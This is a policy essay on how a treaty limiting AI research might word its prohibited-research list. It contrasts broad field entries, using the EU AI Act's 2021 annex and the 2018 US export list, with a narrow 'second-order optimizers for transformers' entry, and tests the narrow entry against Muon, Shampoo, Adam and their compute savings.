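Criminal law allows some flexible wording, especially if the government must prove what the defendant knew. *McFadden v. United States*, a 2015 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a man who supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine. Federal law treats an unlisted drug as a listed one if it is intended for human consumption, its chemical structure is "substantially similar", and it has a similar effect or the seller claims or intends that it does. McFadden had evidently studied the law's wording, since some of his labels said that the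 product was not for human consumption, or that it did not contain certain listed drugs or their analogues.

A jury convicted McFadden, but the Court found that the trial judge had not fully explained what McFadden had to know to be guilty. Prosecutors can prove that knowledge by showing that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was. They can also prove it by showing that he knew the features that made the substance an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law. McFadden argued that the law would be too vague unless prosecutors had to prove he knew those features. The Court answered that a knowledge requirement already reduces vagueness. It did not decide whether "substantially similar" is too uncertain, but said that requiring knowledge of the features would not have solved that problem.

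An American law against listed research might well include a similar knowledge requirement. Prosecutors could easily meet it under a technique-level entry, since anyone who builds a second-order optimizer for a transformer knows that it uses curvature and what kind of model it trains. They would struggle to meet it under an effect-based entry, because a researcher who tries out an idea doesn't yet know whether it will cut training costs "dramatically". The researcher does know once the results are in, so the law could punish further development or publication much more easily than the experiment that produced the discovery.

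Punishing publication raises a different constitutional problem, which does concern breadth. American courts can strike down a law that restricts too much speech, even if the law also covers things the government may properly forbid. Diver attributes this "overbreadth" doctrine to the belief that speech is often worth more to society than to the speaker. Both versions of the treaty would stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. If the list said "optimization methods", a professor would know exactly which lectures were banned, but would have a strong argument that the law went too far.

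## What happens when an entry names a whole field, such as "optimization methods"?

No government has banned research on optimization, but the European Commission and the US Commerce Department have both drawn up lists that name whole fields of AI. The Commission's list, which included "optimization methods", appeared in the first draft of the EU's AI Act, a law that mostly regulates AI products. Critics began attacking the list within months. The American list named eleven areas of AI that might need export controls. Both texts largely left academic research alone, so they are imperfect tests of a research ban, but they show who objects to field-level wording and how officials respond.

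### The European list of 2021

Under the Commission's proposal of April 2021, software counted as an AI system if it met two conditions. It had to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people had set, and its developers had to have used a technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three clauses:

- machine learning
- approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists
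- "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods"

(Bayesian estimation is a way of revising a probability as new evidence arrives.)

The third clause caused much of the trouble. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) explains that AI developers rely on these methods, but so do the developers of almost any other software. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), a paper for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that the condition about outputs excluded almost nothing, since people write nearly all software to produce some output for some purpose. Whether software counted as AI therefore depended on the annex, and a basic linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, was enough to satisfy it. One of the paper's examples is a city that uses a regression model to set road charges by vehicle,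 time and area. London has had road pricing since 2003, and few people would call it AI.

The second clause was just as broad. Barczentewicz and Mueller imagine a school with a spreadsheet formula that checks whether an applicant's postcode is in its catchment area. The formula is "logic-based", so it would count as AI. Because it helps decide who gets an education, it would also count as high-risk, and the school would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment.

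DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, objected specifically to the inclusion of statistical and optimization methods, which it called "basic" algorithms. Seven national AI associations complained in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the definition covered almost any existing or future software. These groups had an obvious interest in a narrower law. The Danish government had less interest in one, but it also complained, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that the definition covered common statistical systems that had been around for decades.

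Arguments like this can take up a lot of an official body's time. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a task force that New York City set up in 2017 to address the city's use of automated decision systems. A city agency told the task force that its definition might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force hoped only to define which systems should be subject to oversight.

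### The defence of a broad definition

Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, supported broad coverage but wanted to define AI by its uses and label the techniques listed in the annex as examples, so that the law would cover any automated system with similar outcomes. They worried that a complete list gives companies a reason to drop a well-understood technique for an obscure one that the law doesn't mention.

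Renda and Engler (2023) argue in *What's in a Name?* that if the Act covered only machine learning, a developer could train a model in the usual way, rewrite the result as step-by-step code, and sell it as ordinary software. They add that simple methods can do as much harm as complicated ones. When a lender rejects an applicant without explanation, the applicant knows equally little about the reason whether the lender used a linear regression or a neural network. O'Shaughnessy gives the example of the algorithm that assigned British exam grades in 2020, which used decades-old statistical methods. Senior civil servants resigned after the uproar over it.

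The defenders answered the charge of over-inclusion by saying that the definition was only a first filter. The heavy duties applied to high-risk systems, which the Commission's impact assessment put at 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems. The definition's precision, in the sense used in the earlier comparison of invented entries, was therefore 5 to 15 percent, meaning that it covered between 6 and 19 other systems for every high-risk one. Renda and Engler found this acceptable because most of the others would have no new obligations. Barczentewicz and Mueller had already disputed the estimate because the Commission's own supporting study described the true proportion as unknown. They also expected careful companies to study the law whatever their risk category, in case the categories widened.

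Only some of this reasoning applies to a list of prohibited research. A regression model can treat a loan applicant unfairly, which is a good reason to include it in a law about fairness, but it doesn't help anyone get around a cap on computation. Haataja and Bryson worry about pushing developers toward inferior techniques because they want companies to use the best-understood method available, whereas the drafters of a treaty would be pleased if researchers had to use worse optimizers. Both kinds of law are open to avoidance, since people can redesign an optimizer to escape a research ban just as they can rewrite a model to escape a product law.

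### How the annex disappeared

The Commission expected new techniques to appear and gave itself the power to update the annex, but additions had to have characteristics "similar to the techniques and approaches listed therein" (quoted in Hoffmeister, 2023, *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*). Like Parchomovsky and Stein's catalogs, the annex could therefore grow only by adding items that resembled those already listed, though the list was so broad that almost anything would have resembled something on it.

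In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the annex. Its new definition named only machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge. Trincado Castán found that the Council had moved optimization to the explanatory notes at the start of the law. Their descriptions of the two remaining approaches included Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods, and logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Trincado Castán reads the text as covering these methods only when developers use them to build one of the two named kinds of AI.

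The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had suggested an even narrower definition, limited to machine learning, but it still included "optimization approaches" under the machine learning heading. Machine learning is difficult to describe without optimization, because training a model is itself an optimization problem.

The full Parliament dropped the list of techniques in June 2023 and largely adopted a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has no annex of techniques either. It defines AI by what a system does, and its central requirement is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

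### The exclusion for mathematical optimization

That description still needed explaining, and the European Commission first published guidance on it in February 2025, in the non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The guidelines include search and optimization methods among the techniques that can make a system AI, but a few paragraphs later they place "systems for improving mathematical optimization" outside the definition. The exclusion covers systems that speed up or approximate established methods, such as linear or logistic regression. One example is a machine learning model that imitates the behaviour of clouds so that a weather forecast takes less computation.

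The table compares how the 2021 wording and the 2025 guidelines would treat some simple cases.

| System | 2021 proposal | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula that checks school catchment areas | Covered | Not covered |
| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules | Covered | Not covered |
| Machine learning model that speeds up a weather simulation | Covered | Not covered |
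| Program that fits a logistic regression faster | Covered | Not covered |
| Logistic regression that helps decide who receives public benefits | Covered | Disputed |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Covered | Covered |

The dispute over benefits matters because regression is one of the most widely used methods in statistics. Nearly four years after the first draft of Europe's AI law, specialists could not agree whether the law covered it. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, observes that the exclusion could have a large effect, since companies often use regression to assess credit risk and in underwriting. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagrees that such uses are excluded. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers only changes that make a system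 run more efficiently, whereas a regression used to judge people's eligibility for benefits adjusts how the system makes decisions.

ICCL also objects to one of the Commission's tests, which treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is too basic to be AI. The objection is fair for a product law, because an old method can still harm people. The test would make more sense in a research ban. A treaty cannot erase knowledge of a method that statisticians have used for fifty years, so exempting the method in its current form would weaken the ban very little.

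Copying the European Commission's whole exclusion for mathematical optimization into a treaty would be a mistake, however. It would free the hospital statistician who wants to fit a readmission model faster, but it could also free a laboratory whose new optimizer halves the computation needed to train a language model, since that improves mathematical optimization too. The Commission excludes these systems partly because they improve only computational performance, but such improvements endanger a treaty built around a cap on computation.

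### The American list of 2018

In 2018 the US Congress told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. The department's export office asked the public for help in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The notice set out fourteen categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The one for AI had eleven examples:

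- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing
- planning
- audio and video manipulation, such as deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

The list covers much of optimization without naming it, including genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best candidate solutions. The entry for planning gives scheduling as an example, so it would include a program that plans factory shifts with handwritten rules.

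The bureau called the categories representative and asked for criteria to find specific technologies within them; it did not propose to control everything they covered. It also said it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research, which broadly means research that scientists intend to publish. For any technology it selected, the law required at least a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo.

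The control that followed in January 2020 was much narrower. It applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a design widely used for images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar geographic data. The software also had to let the user mark objects through a graphical interface, adjust the marked samples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and find matching objects in other images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada.

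The "computer vision" entry had come to cover only one type of program for one type of image. It was now narrower than many entries that name a technique, and it shared their usual weakness, since a company could avoid it by leaving out the graphical interface or by training a transformer on the images instead of a convolutional network.

This history is weaker evidence against broad entries than it looks. Congress had instructed the department to consider whether other countries were developing the same technology and whether controls would hold back American research. Those concerns favour narrow controls when one country acts alone. They would matter less under a treaty that bound every major AI developer, because a company that stopped its work would not lose the market to a foreign rival.

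The 2018 list also shows an advantage of naming fields. Today's large language models still fall under neural networks and natural language processing, and developers use reinforcement learning in post-training. The bureau's examples were brain modelling, time series prediction and classification for neural networks, and machine translation for natural language processing. A reader could not have predicted from these that language models would soon write software. If the bureau had controlled only the examples, it would have missed much of what made the fields important.

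### What "optimization methods" covers outside AI

Most optimization has nothing to do with AI. A van with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, too many to compare one by one, so delivery companies use optimization methods to find a short route. Grid operators use them to decide which power stations should run each hour, so that supply meets demand cheaply without overloading the lines. An aircraft engineer might use them to search for the wing shape with the least drag that is still strong enough to fly.

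Statistics depends on optimization just as heavily. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay from their ages. To fit a straight line by the usual method, a statistician chooses the two numbers *a* and *b* that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − a − b xᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the age of patient *i*, yᵢ is the number of days that patient stayed, and Σ means adding up over all the patients. Training a language model is a problem of the same form, with billions of parameters instead of two and words to predict instead of days. An entry that says only "optimization methods" mentions neither difference, so it cannot separate the two projects.

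Existing subject labels would not separate them either. arXiv, where machine learning researchers post many of their papers, has a mathematics category called Optimization and Control that also covers operations research and game theory. Machine learning has its own category. An inspector who relied on Optimization and Control would wrongly include a great deal of work on routing and control systems, and would miss new neural network optimizers that researchers had filed under machine learning.

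### The case for naming a field anyway

The best argument for covering a whole field is that useful ideas can come from distant parts of it. An entry limited to research on neural networks would have missed two early papers whose ideas are now used to train them. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a way to solve an equation when every measurement contains random error, by taking gradually smaller steps. Language model training uses the same idea, since each step relies on a rough estimate of the slope from a small sample of the text. In 1964 the Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak showed that a search can go faster if each step keeps some of the momentum of the previous one, and most optimizers for neural networks now do something similar.

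But this hardly shows that anyone should have banned them. Robbins and Monro could not have known what their method would be used for, and statisticians and engineers have found many other uses for it. An idea from a distant field also has no effect on language models until someone tries it on one. A narrower entry could prohibit adapting and testing the idea on language models without prohibiting the original mathematics.

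Whether a ban on adaptation would be enough depends on how visible the adaptation is. If it takes a large training run, inspectors have a good chance of noticing it. If a student can do it on a few chips, the ban may be very hard to enforce, which strengthens the case for restricting the field the ideas come from. The analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that such small-scale work is common. But this makes any entry difficult to enforce, because inspectors who can't find a student testing an optimizer on eight chips are unlikely to find a mathematician working with pen and paper.

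Broad wording is also harder to evade, since researchers have to change their work more to fall outside it. Renda and Engler add that developers often combine several techniques in one system, so a narrow definition leads to constant arguments about which parts the law covers. A broad definition avoids most of these arguments.

O'Shaughnessy recommends starting with a broad scope and narrowing it only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms unique to particular complex algorithms. Legislators would write the broad definition, and agencies that can move faster would work out the details. Renda and Engler propose a similar arrangement, in which a European AI office and each industry's regulators would name the techniques that are risky in particular settings. The Research Controls division in the MIRI treaty would have much the same job.

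The European Commission tried to narrow its definition of an AI system to exclude some mathematical optimization, but lawyers and campaigners still dispute what the exclusion covers. The Commission also concluded that no exhaustive list of systems inside or outside the definition was possible. An agency enforcing a ban on research into "optimization methods" would face the same difficulty with every exemption it wrote, and each unclear exemption would leave some harmless projects in doubt.

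### Why a ban would cost more

Annex I provoked these objections even though it prohibited nothing by itself. It helped determine which systems the Act covered, and most of those had no new duties. Hoffmeister adds that a scientific institution would usually not have counted as a provider under the proposal, because it does not develop products for the market. The American notice could lead only to export controls, and it did not affect fundamental research. A treaty that used the same field names to prohibit research would have none of these limits.

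Cost estimates for the AI Act give a rough idea of the difference. Haataja and Bryson report the Commission's estimate that the requirements for a high-risk system would add €6,000 to €7,000 to a typical project costing €170,000. If 10 out of 100 such projects were high-risk, the requirements would add €65,000 in total at €6,500 each, or about 0.4 percent of the €17 million spent on all 100. Banning everything that met the definition would instead stop the full €17 million of work, about 260 times as much.

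The €6,500 leaves out some costs, such as outside assessments and human oversight. Barczentewicz and Mueller cite up to €400,000 for a company building its compliance systems from scratch. If compliance cost that much for each of the 10 high-risk projects, the total would be €4 million, still less than a quarter of the cost of the work that a ban would stop. The comparison also values the projects only at what they cost to carry out, and people usually expect a project to be worth more than it costs.

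A ban on research into optimization methods would also draw wider opposition. Technology companies led the complaints about Annex I because they expected to do the paperwork. This ban would give hospitals, airlines, electricity companies and most university mathematics departments a reason to join them.

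## Would "second-order optimizers for transformers" have caught the optimizers that followed?

Hospitals, airlines and mathematics departments would have little reason to oppose a ban on "second-order optimizers for transformers", since hardly any of their work involves one. But such a narrow entry could easily miss the research it was meant to stop. One way to test it is to suppose that drafters had adopted it years ago and check whether it would have covered the optimizers developers have taken up since. The most important of these is Muon, which appeared in late 2024 and has been used to train some of the largest open models. Specialists disagree about what "second-order" means, and whether the entry would cover Muon depends on the definition.

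### Gradient descent and Newton's method

In symbols, the downhill step of gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, is

w ← w − η g

where *w* is the list of parameters, *g* (the gradient) is the list of their slopes, η is the step size, and the arrow means "becomes".

Gradient descent has a weakness: it uses the same step size for every parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its error is ½(100a² + b²), which is lowest when both are zero. The slopes are 100a and b. With a step size above 0.02, *a* overshoots zero by more each time and training fails. With a step size of 0.01, *a* reaches zero in one step, but *b* shrinks by only 1 percent per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

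Newton's method corrects for this by using the curvature:

w ← w − H⁻¹ g

*H*, the Hessian, is the full table of curvatures, and multiplying by *H*⁻¹ is equivalent to dividing by it. In the example, the method divides the first slope by 100 and the second by 1, so both parameters reach zero in one step.

Practical second-order methods approximate this table. K-FAC (2015) describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables. Sophia, presented at a 2024 conference, keeps one rough curvature estimate for each parameter. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) classes both as curvature methods, and the entry would clearly cover either one when used to train a transformer.

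### Adam

Developers have trained most large language models with Adam or its close variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the slope and another of the squared slope:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old slopes fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose slopes are usually steep has a large *v*, so AdamW moves it in smaller steps. This helps with the problem in the example without measuring curvature. At the first step, each average reflects only one slope (after a standard correction), so the ratio is +1 or −1 and every parameter moves by the same amount. AdamW also shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step (weight decay).

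Statisticians call *v* a second moment because it averages squares. This is unrelated to "second-order" in Newton's sense, but researchers mix the terms. *NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls Adam's average of squares "second-order momentum". An inspector relying on papers' wording could conclude that the entry bans Adam, the field's standard optimizer.

### Shampoo and Muon

A layer of a neural network usually stores its parameters in a matrix, which is a grid of numbers. Adam ignores the grid and treats each parameter separately. Shampoo, from 2018, takes the rows and columns into account. If *W* is the matrix of parameters and *G* is the gradient arranged in the same grid, Shampoo computes

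L ← βL + (1 − β) GGᵀ

R ← βR + (1 − β) GᵀG

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Gᵀ is *G* with its rows and columns swapped. *L* records how the slopes in different rows vary together, and *R* does the same for columns. The last line weakens patterns that have been strong in recent gradients and strengthens weak ones. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full Hessian would contain about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ numbers, while *L* and *R* together contain about 34 million. A later method, SOAP, uses *L* and *R* to rotate the gradient onto better axes, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back.

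Muon does without *L* and *R*. It keeps only a running total of gradients, *M*, in which older gradients gradually fade (the momentum), and evens out the patterns in it:

M ← μM + G

O = UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

W ← W − ηO

The middle line uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into patterns (stored in *U* and *V*) and the strength of each pattern (stored in Σ). Muon keeps the patterns and sets every strength to 1. According to *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), the purpose is to keep the model from learning along only a few dominant directions.

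An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it. It divides *M* by its overall size to get a matrix *X*, then repeats one calculation, usually five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which makes the singular values of a matrix roughly equal but doesn't measure curvature. Searching a laboratory's code for the word "Newton" would therefore flag Muon for the wrong reason.

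### One gradient, four optimizers

A small example shows how these methods differ. Let *G* be the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two patterns, each multiplied by its strength. Pattern A has a strength of 4, and both its rows are (½, ½). Pattern B has a strength of 2, and its rows are (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Each optimizer multiplies its matrix in the table by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameters.

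| Optimizer | Rows of the step | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Shampoo without history | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Muon without momentum | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam's first step ignores pattern B altogether, while Shampoo and Muon give both patterns equal weight. Shampoo and Muon match here for a general reason. Without history, Shampoo's *L* is just GGᵀ and its *R* is GᵀG. If G = UΣVᵀ, then

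(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ

(GᵀG)^(−1/4) = VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ

and because UᵀU and VᵀV cancel out,

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ

which is Muon's step. In the example, Shampoo multiplies the strength of 4 by ½ twice and the strength of 2 by 1/√2 twice, and gets 1 both times.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out this identity, and Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Muon*, describe the two optimizers as exactly equivalent when Muon has no momentum. But developers use neither of these stripped-down versions on large models. Shampoo's history is a large part of its design, and momentum is very important to Muon, which did clearly worse at training small language models when Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*. The approximation also makes a difference, since five rounds of it would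 leave the two patterns in the example with strengths of about 0.69 and 1.11.

Shampoo and Muon have the same calculation at their core, which is still a problem for anyone drafting the list. If Shampoo is a second-order optimizer, a prosecutor can argue that Muon is one too.

### Two meanings of "second-order"

Strictly, an optimizer is second-order if it uses an estimate of curvature. More loosely, the term also includes optimizers that use a layer's matrix structure instead of treating each parameter separately.

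Muon fails the strict test. Two training problems can have the same gradient at a point while the error curves 100 times as sharply in one as in the other. Newton's method would take a step 100 times shorter in the sharply curved problem, but Muon would take the same step in both. Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon and Further*, also observe that when the parameter matrix has only one column, Muon reduces to gradient descent with momentum and steps of a fixed length, which is an ordinary first-order method.

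Xu's August 2026 survey takes this view. It calls Muon "matrix-aware" but not a classical second-order method, because Muon does not estimate a Hessian. Other researchers use the label more freely. *MuonBP* (Khaled, Ozkara and colleagues, 2025) calls both Shampoo and Muon "second-order-inspired". Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA call Muon and SOAP "higher-order", meaning that they approximate second-order information. The NorMuon paper falls between these positions, listing Shampoo and SOAP as second-order methods but Muon under a separate heading.

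Even Shampoo's status is uncertain. Xu mentions it alongside K-FAC and Sophia in a passage on second-order methods, but a table in the same survey separates it from them. The best argument for counting Shampoo as second-order is statistical. If a model's predicted probabilities are correct, the average squared slope equals the average curvature. Shampoo's *L* and *R* come from products of slopes, so they hold some information about curvature once a model predicts well. But the same argument would make Adam second-order, because its *v* is also an average of squared slopes.

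Khona and colleagues also note that SOAP without its rotation is exactly AdamW. SOAP is built on Shampoo, and Shampoo without its history is Muon without momentum. A drafter who wanted to prohibit Shampoo but allow AdamW would have to divide a family of methods in which removing a step from one produces another.

Some researchers have since deliberately added curvature information to Muon. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) describes Go-Muon, which adjusts Muon's step using statistics like those in K-FAC. The paper's comparison of optimizers lists no such statistics for ordinary Muon. The table shows how the entry would apply to each method on a transformer.

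| Optimizer | What determines its steps | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Average slope and squared slope of each parameter | Not covered | Not covered |
| K-FAC, Sophia | Estimated curvature | Covered | Covered |
| Shampoo, SOAP | Row and column statistics of past gradients | Disputed | Covered |
| Muon | Patterns in the running total of gradients | Not covered | Covered |
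| Go-Muon | The same patterns, adjusted for estimated curvature | Covered | Covered |

Oddly, the strict reading of the entry would prohibit a modest experiment with Go-Muon if its model were a transformer, but would allow a company to train a trillion-parameter model with Muon. The experiment compared the two optimizers on small collections of text. Compared with Muon, Go-Muon lowered a summary of the training loss by 0.38 percent on Penn Treebank and by 3.71 percent on Tiny Shakespeare, the smaller of the two collections.

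A criminal court would probably adopt the strict reading, because the rule of lenity favours the narrowest plausible one. An agency such as the treaty's Research Controls division might prefer the loose reading, and it could quote NVIDIA's researchers in support. "Second-order optimizers for transformers" has no settled meaning when applied to Muon, although it looked transparent in Diver's sense. More expertise would not settle the matter, because the researchers agree about what Muon computes and disagree only about what to call it.

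Researchers would also change how they label their methods under a ban. Calling a method "higher-order" currently gives them a little prestige, but they could just as accurately describe Muon as gradient descent with evenly sized steps. An official who relied on the loose reading would soon find very few papers that used the term "higher-order".

### What "for transformers" leaves out

Muon works on almost any matrix of parameters, in any kind of model. One of its first successes was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs used to test image classifiers. According to PyPI's *Muon optimizer* page, Muon cut the record time for training a classifier to 94 percent accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on a single A100 chip. The model in that contest is a convolutional network rather than a transformer, so the entry would not have covered the experiment even on the loosest reading of "second-order".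 Muon also improved the speed record for training a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35.

A researcher could therefore invent and publish an optimizer using only image models, and the entry would apply only once somebody tried it on a transformer. Trying Muon on a transformer takes very little work, because PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, now includes it as a standard option. The CIFAR-10 run would be almost impossible to notice. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run used less than 10¹⁵ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the level at which the MIRI treaty starts to monitor training.

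The entry's wording also leaves it unclear whether a mixed design counts as a transformer. The largest model in the tests by Khona and colleagues, with 72 billion parameters, combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which process text differently.

No large model uses Muon for everything. Muon updates the matrices in the hidden layers, and AdamW updates the rest, including the tables that turn text into numbers and the final layer that produces predictions (*MeqMuon*, 2026). A laboratory accused of using a second-order optimizer could fairly reply that it trained part of its model with AdamW, the ordinary optimizer.

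### How much computation the newer optimizers save

The harm that missing Muon would do to a cap depends on how much computation Muon saves, and the best-known estimate is large. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained models of several sizes with Muon and AdamW and fitted curves relating loss to computation. In their tests, Muon needed about 52 percent of the FLOP that AdamW needed to reach the same loss. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9, or about four months of progress at a rate of sixfold a year and seven months at threefold.

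They reached this figure only after changing Muon. In an early test with an 800-million-parameter model, the original version learned faster at first, but some of its parameters then grew too large. Liu and colleagues added AdamW's weight decay and adjusted the size of the step to the shape of each matrix:

W ← W − η (0.2 √max(A, B) O + λW)

*A* and *B* are the numbers of rows and columns, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The modified version beat both AdamW and the original. Neither of these small engineering changes involves curvature, but they helped make Muon useful for large models.

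Liu and colleagues' results warrant some caution because they were testing a method they had just improved. Mehta and colleagues found similar savings, with Muon needing 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's computation, but their models had at most about 200 million parameters. Their AdamW baseline also looks weak. Plain momentum rarely beats a well-tuned AdamW on a transformer, but when they removed Muon's main step and kept only the momentum, training reached the target in 22,000 steps, compared with 33,000 for AdamW and 17,000 for full Muon.

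Broader comparisons found smaller gains. Xu describes a test of ten optimizers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best matrix-based methods were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on the small models, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon did best in shorter training runs, but methods like SOAP could overtake it in longer ones.

The NorMuon results also imply that ordinary Muon had a modest advantage over Adam, of around 10 percent. NorMuon is a version of Muon that evens out the updates to different rows of each matrix. In a test on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that NorMuon trained 21.74 percent more efficiently than Adam and 11.31 percent more efficiently than Muon.

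A gain that small could almost disappear in practice. Large models are spread over many chips, and Muon has to gather each matrix in one place before it can even out the patterns. Khaled and colleagues put the loss of training speed at 5 to 10 percent. If Muon cuts computation by a factor of 1.1 but runs 8 percent slower, the developer finishes only about 1 percent sooner. Their variant, MuonBP, gathers the full matrices only occasionally and recovers most of the lost speed. NVIDIA has since measured a very small loss with its newer software. Under a treaty that counts FLOP, the saved computation would matter even if the developer saved no time.

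The largest public tests, by Khona and colleagues in 2026, used models with up to 72 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Muon and SOAP both beat AdamW, and SOAP did slightly better than Muon. Their main advantage was with large batches, where the model processes more text between updates. AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Larger batches let a developer use more chips at once and finish training sooner.

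The test scores were less consistent. With a 30-billion-parameter model and equal batch sizes, Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics and AdamW 79.7, but they tied at 62.2 on coding. With the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's and scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). These results make it unlikely that Muon's advantage vanishes in large models, but they don't show that it halves the compute needed to train them.

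Muon's gain is therefore plausibly a factor of about 1.1 to nearly 2, depending on model size, training length and how carefully the researchers tuned AdamW. Even the low end is about as large as the gain from the 10 percent optimizer that the November treaty would probably let through.

Other optimizers have produced similar gains without using curvature or matrix structure. AdEMAMix is essentially Adam with an extra, much slower average of past slopes. Xu reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it on 101 billion pieces of text matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion, about 51 percent as much text. Xu warns against expecting the same saving elsewhere. In a comparison of eleven methods on models of up to 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix was among the strongest in the tests with larger models and batches. The entry would not cover AdEMAMix, because it is a first-order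 method on either reading.

### How Muon reached the largest models

Muon's main idea, evening out the patterns in a gradient, is older than the transformer. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) cites papers from 2015 on spectral descent, which does the same thing. A later method, Orthogonal-SGDM, evened out each gradient and then averaged the results. Muon averages first, and Li and colleagues found that this order works much better, because averaging removes noise that evening out would amplify. An entry that described Orthogonal-SGDM step by step would have missed Muon.

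Keller Jordan and six co-authors published Muon as a blog post in late 2024. In February 2025, Moonshot AI announced Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon on 5.7 trillion pieces of text. Only about 3 billion of Moonlight's parameters are active for any piece of text, so training took roughly 10²³ FLOP, which is between the MIRI treaty's two limits. In mid-2025 Moonshot followed it with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. That was Muon's first known use at frontier scale, well under a year after the blog post. If a treaty body revised its list once a year, all of this could have happened between two revisions.

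Muon has since spread to other companies. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The company used Muon for most of the model and AdamW for the rest, and credits Muon with faster and more stable training. The run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's upper limit. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 are both leading open models, which anyone can download. Companies that keep their models private rarely disclose their optimizers, so Muon may be more widely used than is publicly known.

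### Entries drafted in 2018, 2022 and 2024

A drafter who wrote "second-order optimizers for transformers" would probably have added some well-known examples, and officials would have used those to interpret the entry. The table's assumptions are that the drafter knew the research of the time and that officials treated methods derived directly from a listed one as covered.

| When drafted | Likely examples | Clearly covered | Missed or doubtful |
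|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | K-FAC, Shampoo | Sophia, SOAP | Muon, AdEMAMix |
| 2022 | K-FAC, Shampoo and its versions for large clusters | Sophia, SOAP | Muon, AdEMAMix |
| 2024, before Muon | The same, and Sophia | Sophia, SOAP | Muon, AdEMAMix |
| 2024, after Muon | The same, and Muon | Sophia, SOAP, Muon, NorMuon, Go-Muon | AdEMAMix |

The six years between the first and third rows make almost no difference to what the entry would have caught. Researchers learned a lot about curvature methods in that time, but Muon, the optimizer that large developers eventually adopted, does not estimate curvature. A drafter would have had to wait until Muon was published to be sure of covering it, and even then the entry would have missed AdEMAMix.

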